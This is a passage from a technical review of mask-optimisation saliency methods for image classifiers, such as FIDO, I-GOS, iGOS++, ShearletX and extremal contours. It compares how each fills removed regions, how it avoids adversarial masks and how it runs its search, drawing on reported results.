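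| Bird region filled with | Original bird | Blur | Grey | Inpainted content | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 92.3% | 26.4% | 13.3% | 8.9% | 4.4% |

Agarwal and Nguyen say that birds remain three times more recognisable after blurring or greying than after inpainting. That is right for blurring, but the ratio for greying is only 1.5. Noise gave the lowest accuracy, but it isn't necessarily the best way to remove a bird, because it can also lower accuracy by disrupting the classifier's response to the rest of the picture.

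Blur can also fail to remove the evidence, however large the mask is. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 correctly classified images entirely with σ = 10, the average probability of the right class was still 0.32. On many images, then, a deletion search with this blur can't bring the probability close to zero just by covering the object.

Grey has the opposite problem, because it can sharply lower the probability of the correct class while the object is in full view. In one photograph of a freight car, greying out much of the background lowered a classifier's probability for that class from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still visible. Agarwal and Nguyen also examined 100,000 images that LIME had made by greying out random superpixels. For about a fifth of them, the classifier's top label was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom), whatever the original photograph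 showed. When they inpainted random superpixels instead, the top labels were spread almost evenly over the classes.

### Filling the hole with generated content

The case for generated content starts from what "removing" a region ought to mean. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define it as the classifier not having seen the region. The score should then be an average over everything that could plausibly have been there:

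p(class | kept pixels) = average over plausible fillings of p(class | kept pixels, filling)

FIDO, a method by Chang and colleagues, replaces masked regions with content from a generative model. Its main version uses CA-GAN, an inpainter that fills a hole with texture to match its surroundings.

An inpainter requires each pixel to be either missing or present, so it can't use a mask value of 0.4. FIDO therefore searches over probabilities. Each cell of a 56 by 56 grid has a probability of being marked in a random mask of zeros and ones. In each of 300 rounds, the program draws a batch of these masks, fills the holes, computes the model's scores and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. Random draws of 0 or 1 have no gradient, so the program replaces them with a smooth approximation whose values lie close to 0 or 1. The final probabilities are the saliency map.

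Chang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, thresholding Fong and Vedaldi's continuous mask before inpainting. The results depended heavily on the threshold and were much worse than FIDO's at every threshold they tried.

They then compared six fillings within FIDO, using the preservation objective, the classifier ResNet and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They measured localisation error, which is the share of images for which a box around the mask fails to match a person's box around the object, and the saliency metric from *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. To compute the saliency metric, they cropped the image to the smallest box around the mask, enlarged the crop and classified it. The metric is the logarithm of the box's area (counted as at least 5% of the image) minus the logarithm of the class probability. Lower values are better, and a small box with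 a high class probability gets a low value.

| Filling | Average colour | Blur | Noise | Local average | Autoencoder | CA-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency metric | 0.836 | 0.766 | 0.728 | 0.543 | 0.433 | −0.021 |
| Localisation error | 53.1% | 51.6% | 50.8% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 57.0% |

CA-GAN had by far the best score on the saliency metric and the worst localisation. Chang and colleagues attribute the poor localisation to how little the masks cover, since a few small regions can be enough for the classifier, while a box drawn by a person contains the whole object. Some masks also marked context, such as parts of the net around a tench, a freshwater fish.

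The local average deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It fills each hole with the mean of the visible pixels nearby, without a learned model, yet it achieves a good part of the improvement over a fixed colour and has the lowest localisation error of the six. Some of the benefit of generated content may therefore come from matching the surroundings.

Chang and colleagues also counted how many pixels they had to replace, in order of saliency, to lower the score by a given amount. FIDO with CA-GAN needed the fewest replacements. They acknowledge that the test favours CA-GAN, because they also used it to replace the pixels when testing. But the local average and the autoencoder, a network that reconstructs pictures from a compressed form, also did better than blur, noise and plain colour.

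### Which objective suits an inpainter

Agarwal and Nguyen used the same inpainter as FIDO but argued that preservation is the wrong objective for it. Under preservation, the inpainter receives a fragment of the object and has to generate a background, which it wasn't trained to do. In their bird photographs, it copied feathers and beaks into the background. Under deletion, it receives the background and only has to extend it across the hole.

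Their own method, MP2-G, uses deletion. It also simplifies Fong and Vedaldi's search by dropping the area penalty, the smoothness penalty and the random shifts. The mask starts with nothing removed and grows by two cells at a time, always those with the largest gradients, until the class probability falls to chance level. MP2 is the same search with a blur instead of the inpainter. On 2,000 ImageNet images, the results were:

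| | Fong and Vedaldi's search | MP2 (blur) | MP2-G (inpainter) | FIDO with CA-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error | 29.35% | 24.4% | 24.03% | 27.9% |
| Deletion score | 0.1654 | 0.1530 | 0.1311 | 0.1638 |

Nearly all of the gain in localisation came from the simpler search, and the inpainter added less than half a percentage point. The inpainter helped the deletion score more, even though the test removed pixels by setting them to a constant, which the search had never used. LIME with an inpainter had the better deletion score in Agarwal and Nguyen's results, at 0.1171, although they write that MP2-G had the best of all eight methods they ran.

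MP2-G's lead over FIDO is weaker evidence for deletion than Agarwal and Nguyen suggest, because the two methods also differ in how they search and when they stop. When Chang and colleagues compared the two objectives within FIDO, they saw more artefacts with deletion, especially when the filling was a plain colour. Their explanation is that a deletion search can succeed by raising the probability of any of the 999 other classes, so it has many more ways to succeed by accident than a search that has to raise one particular class.

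### What the inpainter puts back

Feathers in the background result from a more general problem. If the inpainter can reconstruct a missing part from what remains, removing that part has no effect on the score, even if the classifier relies on it. For instance, when Agarwal and Nguyen covered part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car.

Inpainting the removed features can make a mask mark a feature the classifier ignores. Suppose the score is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the classifier ignores x₂, and every picture has either both features or neither, equally often. For the input (1, 1), replacing x₁ with 0 brings the score to 0, and a deletion mask correctly marks x₁ alone. A perfect inpainter, however, restores x₁ because x₂ is present, so the score stays at 1. The score falls only when the mask removes both features, and then only to 0.5 on average, because the inpainter restores both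 half the time. A preservation mask that keeps only x₂ gets a perfect score, because the inpainter again restores x₁.

With an inpainter, the mask shows which parts of the image contain information that the inpainter couldn't recover from the rest. That is worth knowing, but it isn't the same as which parts the classifier uses. The difference matters most for the errors that people hope to find with saliency maps. An inpainter trained on photographs in which every wolf stands in snow would probably put snow around any wolf that the mask keeps. A preservation mask could then leave out the snow even if the classifier relied on it.

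Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, decided against inpainters for this reason and used noise. Chang and colleagues reply in advance that a classifier's behaviour on unnatural images is ill-defined, so an explanation that depends on such images is unsatisfactory. Both objections seem right to me-

 they concern different risks, and neither replacement avoids both.

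### A distractor made from the same picture

The 2026 method SEAMS uses neither an inpainter nor a plain background. Trędowicz and colleagues mix three images: the original x, a blurred copy, and a distractor, which is a badly distorted copy of the same photograph. The program makes the distractor by rotating the photograph to any angle, resizing and swirling it, changing its colours, reducing it to a few brightness levels and pasting grey rectangles over parts of it. With a mask M and a budget α, the masked image is:

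M·x + D·(distractor) + (1 − M − D)·(blurred copy), where D is the smaller of 1 − M and α

The blurred copy preserves the rough layout of the scene. The distractor is there to stop the mask from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring. The search draws four distractors at every step and never reuses one.

However, the distractor has little weight by the end of the search. Where the mask is 0, the background is a fraction α of distractor and 1 − α of blur. The budget α shrinks during the search, to an average of 1.7% for class probabilities, so the final background is on average over 98% blur. The distractor can therefore matter mainly in the early steps, or when the target is an embedding that needs a larger budget. Trędowicz and colleagues say that their masks are sufficient only with the background used in the search.

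### How a mask becomes adversarial

An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier misclassifies it. The usual way to make one is to follow the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the pixels. A mask search uses the same gradient but carries it one step further, through the masking formula to the mask. Qi and colleagues point out that the two optimisation problems are similar apart from the smoothness term.

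The main difference from an adversarial attack is that a mask can only move each pixel towards its replacement, while an attacker can change it in any direction. A mask can still lower the class score substantially by combining many small effects. Suppose a patch of sky has 10,000 pixels, and replacing any one of them changes the class logit by 0.001, up or down at random. Replacing the whole patch changes the logit by only about 0.1, because the effects mostly cancel. But a mask that can vary freely from pixel to pixel can replace just the 5,000 or so pixels that lower the logit, for a total drop of 5. If the other logits stay the same, that reduces a probability of 0.90 to 0.06. The sky contains no evidence for the class, so the whole drop comes from the speckled pattern of the mask.

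Fong and Vedaldi show two examples of adversarial masks. In the first, GoogLeNet recognised a cup with high confidence, and the search could combine constant colour, noise and blur. The mask contained intricate swirls along the cup's rim instead of covering it, and GoogLeNet no longer recognised the cup. In the second, the replacement was a constant colour. The mask should have removed a pole, but left it visible and added sharp, unnatural patterns to the sky.

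The penalty weights in the second case were the same as in the standard search, so those weights alone do not prevent adversarial masks. The replacement also made a difference. Fong and Vedaldi found that constant colour and noise produced artefacts more easily than blur, because they can add new edges to the image. For example, a grey patch on a blue sky has a sharp edge, and a mask can arrange such edges into any pattern, whereas blurring patches of the sky barely changes the image.

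Preservation masks can also be adversarial. When Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues optimised a preservation mask for a photograph of a barn without constraining the mask to be smooth, its edges formed an artificial barn that was not in the photograph.

An adversarial mask is accurate in the sense that the edit it describes does change the score. Fong and Vedaldi accept that such artefacts are informative about the network, but they wanted to explain how it treats ordinary photographs, which almost never contain these patterns.

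### Coarse masks, smoothness penalties and random changes

The simplest way to prevent adversarial masks is to give the mask fewer values. Fong and Vedaldi's 28 by 28 mask has one value for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, so it can't be set separately for neighbouring pixels. In the sky example, optimisation can still select whole blocks that happen to lower the logit when replaced, but most of the pixels' effects within each block cancel. The total drop in the logit shrinks from 5 to about 0.5, which lowers the probability from 0.90 to only about 0.85. The reduction will differ in a real network, where neighbouring pixels don't have independent effects, but the principle is the same. Enlarging the mask smoothly, and blurring it afterwards as Fong and Vedaldi do, also removes the hard edges between blocks.

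Chang and colleagues needed a much coarser mask to remove artefacts when the replacement was a plain average colour than when it came from CA-GAN. Small artefacts still appeared outside the object with CA-GAN.

Penalising total variation discourages patterned masks. The sharp-edged 10 by 10 hole in the previous section had a smoothness penalty of 0.40. A chequerboard in the same square removes half as much but has 200 full jumps between neighbouring values, so its penalty is 2.00. This outweighs any possible benefit from lowering the probability, which can fall by at most 1.

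Fong and Vedaldi's total-variation penalty does little to restrain faint patterns because it cubes each difference between neighbouring mask values. A chequerboard that alternates between 1 and 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.002, a thousandth of the penalty for one that alternates between 1 and 0. Such a pattern could cover the entire 28 by 28 mask for a total penalty of about 0.015. Adversarial changes are often faint, so the search needs other restraints as well. Chang and colleagues saw fewer artefacts as they strengthened the total-variation penalty, but too strong a penalty also erased part of the real signal.

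Random changes during optimisation discourage adversarial masks by making their fine patterns unreliable. Fong and Vedaldi shift the image slightly relative to the mask. If a fine pattern lowers the score only when it lines up with particular pixels, a one-pixel shift can turn the drop into a rise, so the benefit disappears when averaged over many shifts. A mask that covers the whole object works equally well at every shift. Qi and colleagues add random noise to the image each time they compute a gradient, which has a similar effect. SEAMS has no smoothness penalty, so it depends heavily on random crops, shifts and colour changes, which it uses partly to stop the mask from exploiting artefacts of the blurred background.

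### Removing the restraints one at a time

Qi and colleagues tested what two of these restraints contribute. Their search, I-GOS, follows integrated gradients instead of ordinary ones, which the next section explains. They ran it on VGG19 with and without each restraint, at two mask resolutions:

| | Deletion, 224 × 224 | Insertion, 224 × 224 | Deletion, 28 × 28 | Insertion, 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
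| Full method | 0.0336 | 0.5246 | 0.0899 | 0.5701 |
| Without total variation | 0.0308 | 0.3712 | 0.0841 | 0.5181 |
| Without noise | 0.0559 | 0.4194 | 0.0872 | 0.5634 |

At full resolution, dropping total variation slightly improved the deletion score, from 0.0336 to 0.0308, but reduced the insertion score from 0.5246 to 0.3712. As described in the first section, this combination is a sign of an adversarial mask. A speckled pattern in the sky can destroy the prediction, but those bits of sky, revealed on a blurred background, contain nothing the classifier can recognise.

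The result without noise is less clear because both scores got worse, with insertion falling to 0.4194. Qi and colleagues illustrate the effect of noise with a photograph of a daddy longlegs, where the mask covered the full length of the legs with noise but only parts of them without it. They suspect that breaking up each leg in the image was enough to lower the classifier's confidence.

That example also shows why a low insertion score doesn't prove that a mask is adversarial. If the classifier needs unbroken legs, a small cut in each one is a correct answer to the deletion problem. Likewise, the smallest deletion for the function x₁x₂ from the first section is one feature, and revealing that feature alone gives a score of 0. Some of the fall in insertion scores may therefore come from masks that found smaller but genuine sets of necessary pixels. The clearest warning is an insertion curve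 that stays flat until almost the whole image is visible. Qi and colleagues show one such failure, and say that optimised masks usually work badly when the classifier is wrong or gives the class a probability below 0.01.

Removing either restraint did much less harm at 28 by 28, because the coarse grid was already preventing most of the problem. The insertion score fell by 0.052 without total variation, compared with 0.153 at full resolution, and by less than 0.01 without noise.

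### Smoothing without fading

Blurring a mask smooths it but also lowers its peaks. If a one-dimensional mask is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), averaging with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ gives (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0). The middle pixel, which the original mask kept in full, is now kept at half strength.

Fong and colleagues avoid this by taking a maximum instead of an average, an operation they call max-convolution:

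m(u) = max over v of k(u − v)·m̄(v)

Here m̄ is the raw mask that the search adjusts, and k is a soft-edged disc with a value of 1 at its centre. A copy of the disc is centred on each pixel and multiplied by the raw mask value there. Each pixel in the final mask then takes the largest value of any disc covering it. With k = (0.5, 1, 0.5), the same mask becomes (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), which is smooth and still reaches 1.

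The final mask is provably 1 wherever the raw mask is 1, and it never changes more steeply than the disc does. The second property holds whatever the search does, so the search cannot raise the score by making edges sharper than the disc allows, and the method needs no penalty weight to prevent them.

A true maximum passes the gradient back only to the highest disc at each pixel, so the search responds slowly. Fong and colleagues therefore use a smooth maximum, a weighted average that gives higher values exponentially more weight.

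### Masking wavelets and shearlets

Smooth masks can't separate overlapping patterns. In an image of a child playing a harp, a smooth mask that keeps the strings also keeps the parts of the child behind them. One way around this is to mask the components of the image instead of its pixels.

*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) did this with wavelets, in a method called CartoonX. The rate-distortion paper in the previous section uses the same method for its wavelet masks. Kolek and colleagues explain there that the program multiplies each wavelet coefficient of the greyscale image by its mask value, then converts the result back into a picture. This picture is the explanation, and it keeps only the relevant edges and smooth areas of the original.

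ShearletX, the 2022 method of Kolek and colleagues, uses shearlets, which are long, thin patterns at many angles and can describe an edge with fewer coefficients than wavelets. Its objective is:

maximise average of f(masked image) − λ₁ Σm − λ₂ Σ|pixel values of the explanation|

The average is over random noise that replaces the removed coefficients. The first penalty keeps the number of coefficients small. The second removes leftover brightness from the picture, because CartoonX often left blurry areas that were hard to interpret.

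Both methods guard against adversarial masks without penalising roughness. They rely on a theorem that masking shearlet coefficients can't create an edge where the original image had none. In a smooth part of an image, the coefficients shrink very quickly as the patterns get finer, while at an edge they shrink slowly. Multiplying them by mask values between 0 and 1 can make them shrink faster, and so erase an edge, but it can't make them shrink more slowly. A pixel mask, however, can cut a sharp outline into a perfectly flat area. Kolek and colleagues prove a similar result for wavelets.

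The theorem is about continuous images, so they also ran a test on 500 ImageNet photographs. They counted false edges, meaning edge pixels in the explanation that were not edges in the original photograph. Pixel masks without a smoothness constraint had a very large number of false edges, smooth pixel masks had almost none, and ShearletX had slightly more than the smooth masks.

This protection is limited. The theorem applies to the final explanation, but during the search the classifier receives that picture with noise added. A mask can also be adversarial without adding new edges. It could change the score by strengthening some existing textures relative to others, which a count of false edges would not detect.

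Kolek and colleagues also measured how much class probability each explanation retains relative to how much image information it keeps. ShearletX scored higher than the smooth masks on every version of this measure. But the unconstrained pixel masks scored highest on one version, so a high probability from very little information can be a sign of an adversarial mask.

### A contour with 2K + 3 parameters

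Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, go furthest in limiting the mask. Their search adjusts a single closed curve, and the mask is whatever lies inside it. The curve has a centre, and its distance from the centre at angle θ is:

r(θ) = r₀ + real part of Σ w_k e^(ikθ), for k from 1 to K

The constant r₀ gives a circle. Each further term adds a wave with k bumps around the circle, and the complex number w_k sets their height and position. The centre takes two parameters, r₀ takes one, and each w_k takes two, for a total of 2K + 3. Karimzadeh and colleagues use K = 5, so they optimise 13 numbers, compared with 784 for a 28 by 28 mask. They also limit the waves so that the curve cannot collapse to a point or grow without bound.

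To get gradients, they need a soft boundary. A pixel at distance ρ from the centre has the mask value:

m = 1 / (1 + exp(τ·(ρ − r(θ))))

The mask value is close to 1 well inside the curve, 0.5 on it and close to 0 well outside. The sharpness τ rises from 1 to 100 during the search. If the image coordinates run from −1 to 1, a pixel 0.1 inside the curve has a mask value of 0.52 at first and over 0.9999 at the end. Because the mask's edge is soft early on, even distant pixels influence the curve, so it can move across the image to reach the object.

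A penalty of Σ k²|w_k|² discourages wiggly outlines, because doubling the number of bumps in a wave of the same height quadruples the penalty. The rest of the objective resembles the hybrid in the previous section but uses the network's embedding of the image. Keeping the region inside the curve should preserve the embedding, and removing it should change the embedding as much as possible. The replacement is one fixed blurred copy of the image.

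Thirteen numbers are too few to draw a speckled pattern, so the search can't produce the kind of mask that Fong and Vedaldi found in the sky. Karimzadeh and colleagues compared their contours with the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues on 100 images from each of two collections, using ResNet-50. They measured how much of each mask fell inside the object that people had marked. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the contours scored 0.602 and the smooth masks 0.514. On ImageNet, the contours scored 0.779 and the smooth masks 0.806. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on both collections, so the contours seem to do about as well as the smooth masks at finding objects.

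### What the restraints miss

Each restraint rules out some genuine explanations along with the adversarial ones. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method failed to mark very small objects, and attributed this to the area and smoothness penalties. The coarse grid probably contributes. If a single cell of the 28 by 28 mask is set to 0, the later blurring spreads the effect so that even the centre of that 8-pixel block is only about a third removed. To delete a small object completely, the mask has to remove its surroundings too.

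The same problem affects thin objects. Qi and colleagues usually prefer the look of 28 by 28 masks, but they sometimes had to use the full 224 by 224 to capture thin parts, and their method most needs total variation and noise at that resolution. Max-convolution also fills in narrow gaps. With the weights used above, the raw mask (1, 0, 1) becomes (1, 0.5, 1), so the search cannot make the gap less than half visible.

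The contours have the strictest limits. A straight line from the centre to any point of the mask must stay inside the mask, which excludes holes and many concave shapes, such as a crescent. A mask covering a ring-shaped object would also cover its empty middle. Karimzadeh and colleagues also report that their method does worse than pixel masks on classes that differ only in fine detail. The method can use several curves for several objects, but even then it captures elongated objects poorly.

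Retinal blood vessels are an extreme case because they are thin, branching and connected. *SSplain* gives an example where the smoothing in extremal perturbations broke the vessels into separate pieces. Its own method uses the size limit and smoothness penalty described earlier, but also restricts the mask to vessel pixels. The search alternates between improving the score, cutting the mask back to its highest values and clipping them to between 0 and 1, while a penalty keeps the results of these steps close to each other. Black is a natural replacement because the images show only the vessels on a black background, so a removed vessel looks like one that was never there. Ordinary photographs have no such background, and nobody knows in advance which of their pixels could matter.

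## Starting, stepping and stopping the search

Penalties and coarse grids limit which masks a search can return. Within those limits, the mask that gradient descent reaches depends on the starting mask, the direction and length of the steps, and the stopping rule.

### How a search gets stuck

Gradient descent is reliable on a convex function, one shaped like a bowl, because every downhill path there leads to the lowest value. The mask objective isn't convex, and the two-feature function from the first section is enough to show why. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit removed, the deletion loss for min(1, m₁ + m₂) is:

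0.1 × (2 − m₁ − m₂) + min(1, m₁ + m₂)

| Mask | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Loss | 1 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.20 |

As before, the search cannot leave (1, 1) because the score is flat there and the penalty only pushes both values against their upper limit of 1. From (0.4, 0.4) it still reaches (0, 0), because lowering a mask value reduces the score ten times as fast as it adds to the penalty. Both end points are local optima, separated by a ridge with a loss of 1.10. A search that starts at (0.6, 0.6), with 40% of each feature already removed, moves to (1, 1) and returns a blank map.

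In photographs, a local optimum can look like a mask on the wrong object. Qi and colleagues blame local optima for two masks from Fong and Vedaldi's search, one that marked a person instead of the yawl (a sailing boat) and one that marked grass instead of the impala. The picture alone can't confirm this, because a classifier may well use grass to recognise an impala. Comparing losses gives better evidence. If a mask over the impala has a lower loss than the mask over the grass, the search stopped too early.

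Descent can fail in a different way on the other function, x₁x₂. Its deletion loss is 0.1 × (2 − m₁ − m₂) + m₁m₂, and the best masks remove one feature and have a loss of 0.10. From (1, 1), descent lowers both values at the same rate and stops at (0.1, 0.1) with a loss of 0.19. This is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Descent from (1, 0.9) avoids it and ends at (1, 0), while descent from (0.9, 1) ends at (0, 1). The starting mask can therefore determine which of two equally good masks the search returns.

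### Starting masks

| Search | Objective | Starting mask |
|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | Deletion | Smallest centred disc that suppresses the score by 99% |
| Agarwal and Nguyen's version of that search | Deletion | Random values between 0 and 1 |
| MP2 | Deletion | Nothing removed |
| I-GOS | Deletion | Nothing removed |
| Extremal perturbations | Preservation | Everything kept |
| Extremal contours | Both | Large soft circle at the centre |

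Fong and Vedaldi tried starting the mask with random values, all 0, all 0.5 and all 1. They found it best to start with a mask that roughly covers the object and already suppresses the score. Since they don't know where the object is, they centre a disc on the image and try radii from 0 to 175 pixels in steps of 5. They take the smallest disc that suppresses the normalised score by at least 99%, and blur its edge to avoid triggering artefacts. If no disc achieves this, they start with the whole image removed. In the two-feature example, this kind of mask removes both features at the start, which puts the search on the right side of the ridge.

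Extremal perturbations and I-GOS both start from a mask of all ones. Fong and colleagues use preservation, so this mask already has the full score, and the area loss forces the search to remove pixels from it. The all-ones mask is therefore the preservation counterpart of Fong and Vedaldi's disc. I-GOS uses deletion, so the same mask has not lowered the score at all, and because the search may be starting on a plateau, it needs some other help to start reducing the score.

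With two features, half of all random starts land on the right side of the ridge. A random start helps less with a mask of 784 values, because their average is nearly always between 0.48 and 0.52, and enlarging and blurring the mask removes most of the local variation. The search therefore begins with the replacement at about half strength everywhere, apart from slight variation, which is enough to break ties.

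MP2 can start with nothing removed because it deletes two more cells every round, even if the score hasn't changed yet, so a plateau can't stop it. But it never restores a cell that turns out not to have needed deleting.

Karimzadeh and colleagues start their contour as a circle whose radius is a quarter of the image's width. Its boundary is very soft at first, with mask values of 0.62 at the centre and 0.29 in the corners, so distant evidence can attract the curve. In their example, nine starting positions all led to the same object, but they report that a start closer to the evidence converges faster and is less prone to local optima, especially when the object has an irregular shape.

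### The bias of a centred start

A centred start favours whatever is in the middle of the picture. Fong and Vedaldi measured object positions in 8,000 COCO images, resized to 224 pixels across. The average horizontal position was 113 pixels, almost exactly the centre, but the standard deviation was 57, compared with about 65 if objects were equally likely to be anywhere. The centre is therefore a poor guess for many of them. Fong and Vedaldi kept the centred start in their own search, but when they built a comparison method that hides random discs, they sampled the discs' horizontal positions evenly across the image to avoid a strong centre bias.

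The bias matters only if the search fails to restore the irrelevant part of the disc. If the score doesn't depend on a removed pixel, only the penalties can restore that pixel, and Fong and Vedaldi's area penalty has a weight of just 0.0001. With a step size of 0.1, plain gradient descent on this penalty alone would raise the pixel's mask value by 0.003 over 300 rounds. Adam, an optimiser that scales each value's step by the typical size of its gradient, could restore the same pixel in about ten rounds. A mask that covers the middle of the image is therefore worth checking with a second run from an off-centre start, particularly if the search used plain gradient descent.

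### I-GOS: averaging gradients on the way to the removed image

Qi and colleagues direct the search towards a mask that removes the whole image, which ordinary descent doesn't use. The best small mask isn't known in advance, but this one is known to bring the score close to its minimum. The area and smoothness penalties rule it out as an answer, so it serves only as a direction. Qi and colleagues speculate that a search heading towards it, while the penalties hold it back, will find a better mask than a search that follows the local slope.

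Their algorithm, I-GOS, runs as follows:

1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Multiply the current mask by 1/20, 2/20 and so on up to 20/20. Build a masked image from each of these, with fresh noise every time, and average the 20 gradients of the score with respect to the mask.
3. Add the gradient of the area and smoothness penalties, computed at the current mask only.
4. Choose a step length by line search. Try the longest allowed step against the total gradient, clip the mask to between 0 and 1, and compute the loss. If the loss hasn't fallen enough, shorten the step and try again, down to a fixed minimum length.
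5. Take the step and return to the second point, until the loss converges or the rounds run out.

"Enough" in the fourth point means at least β times the step length times the squared length of the total gradient, with β = 0.0001. This is a version of the Armijo condition, a standard test in optimisation, that uses the averaged gradient in place of the ordinary one.

In the two-feature example at (1, 1), the scaled masks are (α, α) for α between 0 and 1. The score rises with slope 1 while α is below 0.5 and is flat after that. A small change in m₁ changes the scaled mask by only α times as much, so the slope with respect to m₁ is α in the first half and 0 in the second. The average is:

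∫₀^0.5 α dα = 0.125

In the first section, integrated gradients gave 0.5 for each feature because it doesn't include this factor of α. Here 0.125 exceeds the penalty of 0.1, so the total gradient is 0.025 for each mask value and the search leaves the plateau where ordinary descent gets stuck.

Step length now matters a lot. A step of length 1 leads to (0.975, 0.975), where the loss is 1.005, slightly higher than before, so the line search rejects it. The loss falls below 1 only when both values are under about 0.44, on the far side of the ridge, and getting there takes a step longer than 22. A step of 40 reaches (0, 0), where the loss is 0.2. Qi and colleagues say that the line search needs a large upper limit. If the limit were 20 here, every trial would fail, and I-GOS would take its minimum step and accept a small rise in the loss.

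The averaged gradient doesn't always move I-GOS away from (1, 1). With a penalty of 0.2 per feature, the best mask still removes both features, for a loss of 0.4, but the averaged gradient of 0.125 is smaller than the penalty, so I-GOS stays at (1, 1). The same happens for any penalty between 0.125 and 0.5. Qi and colleagues also prove that if the score is a quadratic function of the mask with its minimum at full removal, averaging only rescales the ordinary gradient and doesn't change its direction. With 20 points, the factor is 0.525. They have no proof that I-GOS converges in general. They never saw it diverge, but it sometimes stopped at a local optimum.

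### Does a lower loss mean a better mask?

Qi and colleagues ran I-GOS and Fong and Vedaldi's search on VGG19 with 28 by 28 masks and the same penalty weights, which makes the final losses comparable:

| Area weight and smoothness weight | 0.01 and 0.2 | 0.1 and 2 | 1 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss, I-GOS | 0.2241 | 0.3739 | 0.6098 |
| Final loss, Fong and Vedaldi's search | 0.3349 | 0.4857 | 0.6794 |
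| Insertion score, I-GOS | 0.5418 | 0.5624 | 0.5701 |
| Insertion score, Fong and Vedaldi's search | 0.5335 | 0.5307 | 0.5207 |

I-GOS reached a lower loss than the older search at every setting, and its loss was a third lower at the weakest penalties. This is good evidence that the older search was stopping well short of the best mask. However, the insertion scores at the weakest penalties were almost the same, so the much lower loss hardly improved the explanation. The insertion scores diverged only as the penalties grew, presumably because weak penalties allow adversarial masks, and a better optimiser finds those too.

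Some of the improvement comes from the line search. When Qi and colleagues fixed the step length at 1, the insertion score at 28 by 28 fell from 0.5701 to 0.5403, while the deletion score barely changed.

The objective also suggests why these methods usually fail when the class probability is below 0.01. Removing the evidence can lower such a probability by at most 0.01. The area term in Qi and colleagues' experiments seems to be an average over the mask, because if it were a sum with a weight of 1, removing even one cell would add more than the total loss in the table. If so, removing 1% of the image adds 0.01 to the loss, which cancels any possible gain. RISE, which has no penalties to balance, did not seem to perform worse on the low-scoring objects where the optimised masks did poorly.

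### iGOS++ and the choice of optimiser

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective from the Oregon State University group that developed I-GOS, reports that I-GOS still tends to break up important features without covering all of them, which lowers its insertion scores.

Khorram, Lawson and Li (2020), in *iGOS++*, therefore optimise for deletion and insertion together. Their search adjusts two masks, D for deletion and I for insertion, and multiplies them pixel by pixel to get the final mask, P = D·I. Because 0 means removed, P marks whatever either mask marks. The objective is:

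minimise f(x[D]) − f(x[1 − I]) + f(x[P]) − f(x[1 − P]) + penalties on P

The first two terms train each mask for its own task, and the next two train the combined mask for both. The smoothness penalty, also new, is weaker where the image has an edge, so the mask can change sharply at an object's outline but not within an area of even colour. According to the retrospective, iGOS++ raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% at both 28 by 28 and 224 by 224 resolution.

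The line search also changed. I-GOS computes its direction from 20 scaled masks but tests the step on only one, which is why short steps failed in the example above. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2023), in *Diverse Explanations for Object Detectors with Nesterov-Accelerated iGOS++*, write out a test that sums the loss over all the scaled masks. In the example, a step of length 1 from (1, 1) lowers the average score along the path by about 0.006, from 0.750 to about 0.744, and adds only 0.005 to the penalty. The short step therefore passes, and the search can cross the ridge gradually.

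Jiang and colleagues then replaced the line search altogether, because every trial step requires more runs of the model. Nesterov's accelerated gradient takes a step of fixed size and then continues a little further in the direction of its recent movement. In round k, the extra distance is k/(k + 3) of the latest change, so the momentum builds up over the search. They compared it with Adam and Nadam, which combines Adam with Nesterov's method, on Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects. With 100 by 100 masks, they measured:

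| | Line search | Nesterov | Adam | Nadam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score | 0.2370 | 0.2380 | 0.2997 | 0.4621 |
| Insertion score | 0.5455 | 0.5478 | 0.4329 | 0.2951 |

Nesterov's method matched the line search in about half the time, while Adam and Nadam left scattered noise in the masks. A likely reason is that Adam moves pixels with tiny, irrelevant gradients nearly as far as the decisive ones. The same property would help it clear a leftover disc from the centre. But the iGOS++ searches here had at most five rounds, so the table is weak evidence of how Adam would perform in a longer search. Karimzadeh and colleagues use AdamW, a close relative, for about 1,000 rounds, but they optimise only 13 parameters, so it can't disturb individual pixels.

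Jiang and colleagues also use the starting mask to look for several explanations. They divide the mask into a 2 by 2 grid and run the search four times, each time with nonzero starting values in only one cell. They then keep the best of the four masks, judged by the gap between its insertion and deletion scores. This improved the insertion score at 100 by 100 from 0.5478 to 0.5950, though some of the gain is automatic because they selected the mask using the same scores they reported. The selection requires only the image and the model, so anyone can make the same choice for a new image.

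### Searches that don't follow a gradient

If local slopes are misleading, one can test combinations of regions directly. The Oregon State group did this with beam search, which builds a mask patch by patch and keeps several promising candidates at every stage. They divided 5,000 ImageNet images into 7 by 7 patches and looked for masks that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. For about 80% of the images, beam search found one with no more than 20% of the patches, a much higher share than I-GOS or Grad-CAM achieved. The group attributes the gap to the non-convexity of the problem, but part of it must come from the objective, because I-GOS searches for regions to delete and the test was about regions to keep. Beam search is practical only on coarse grids.

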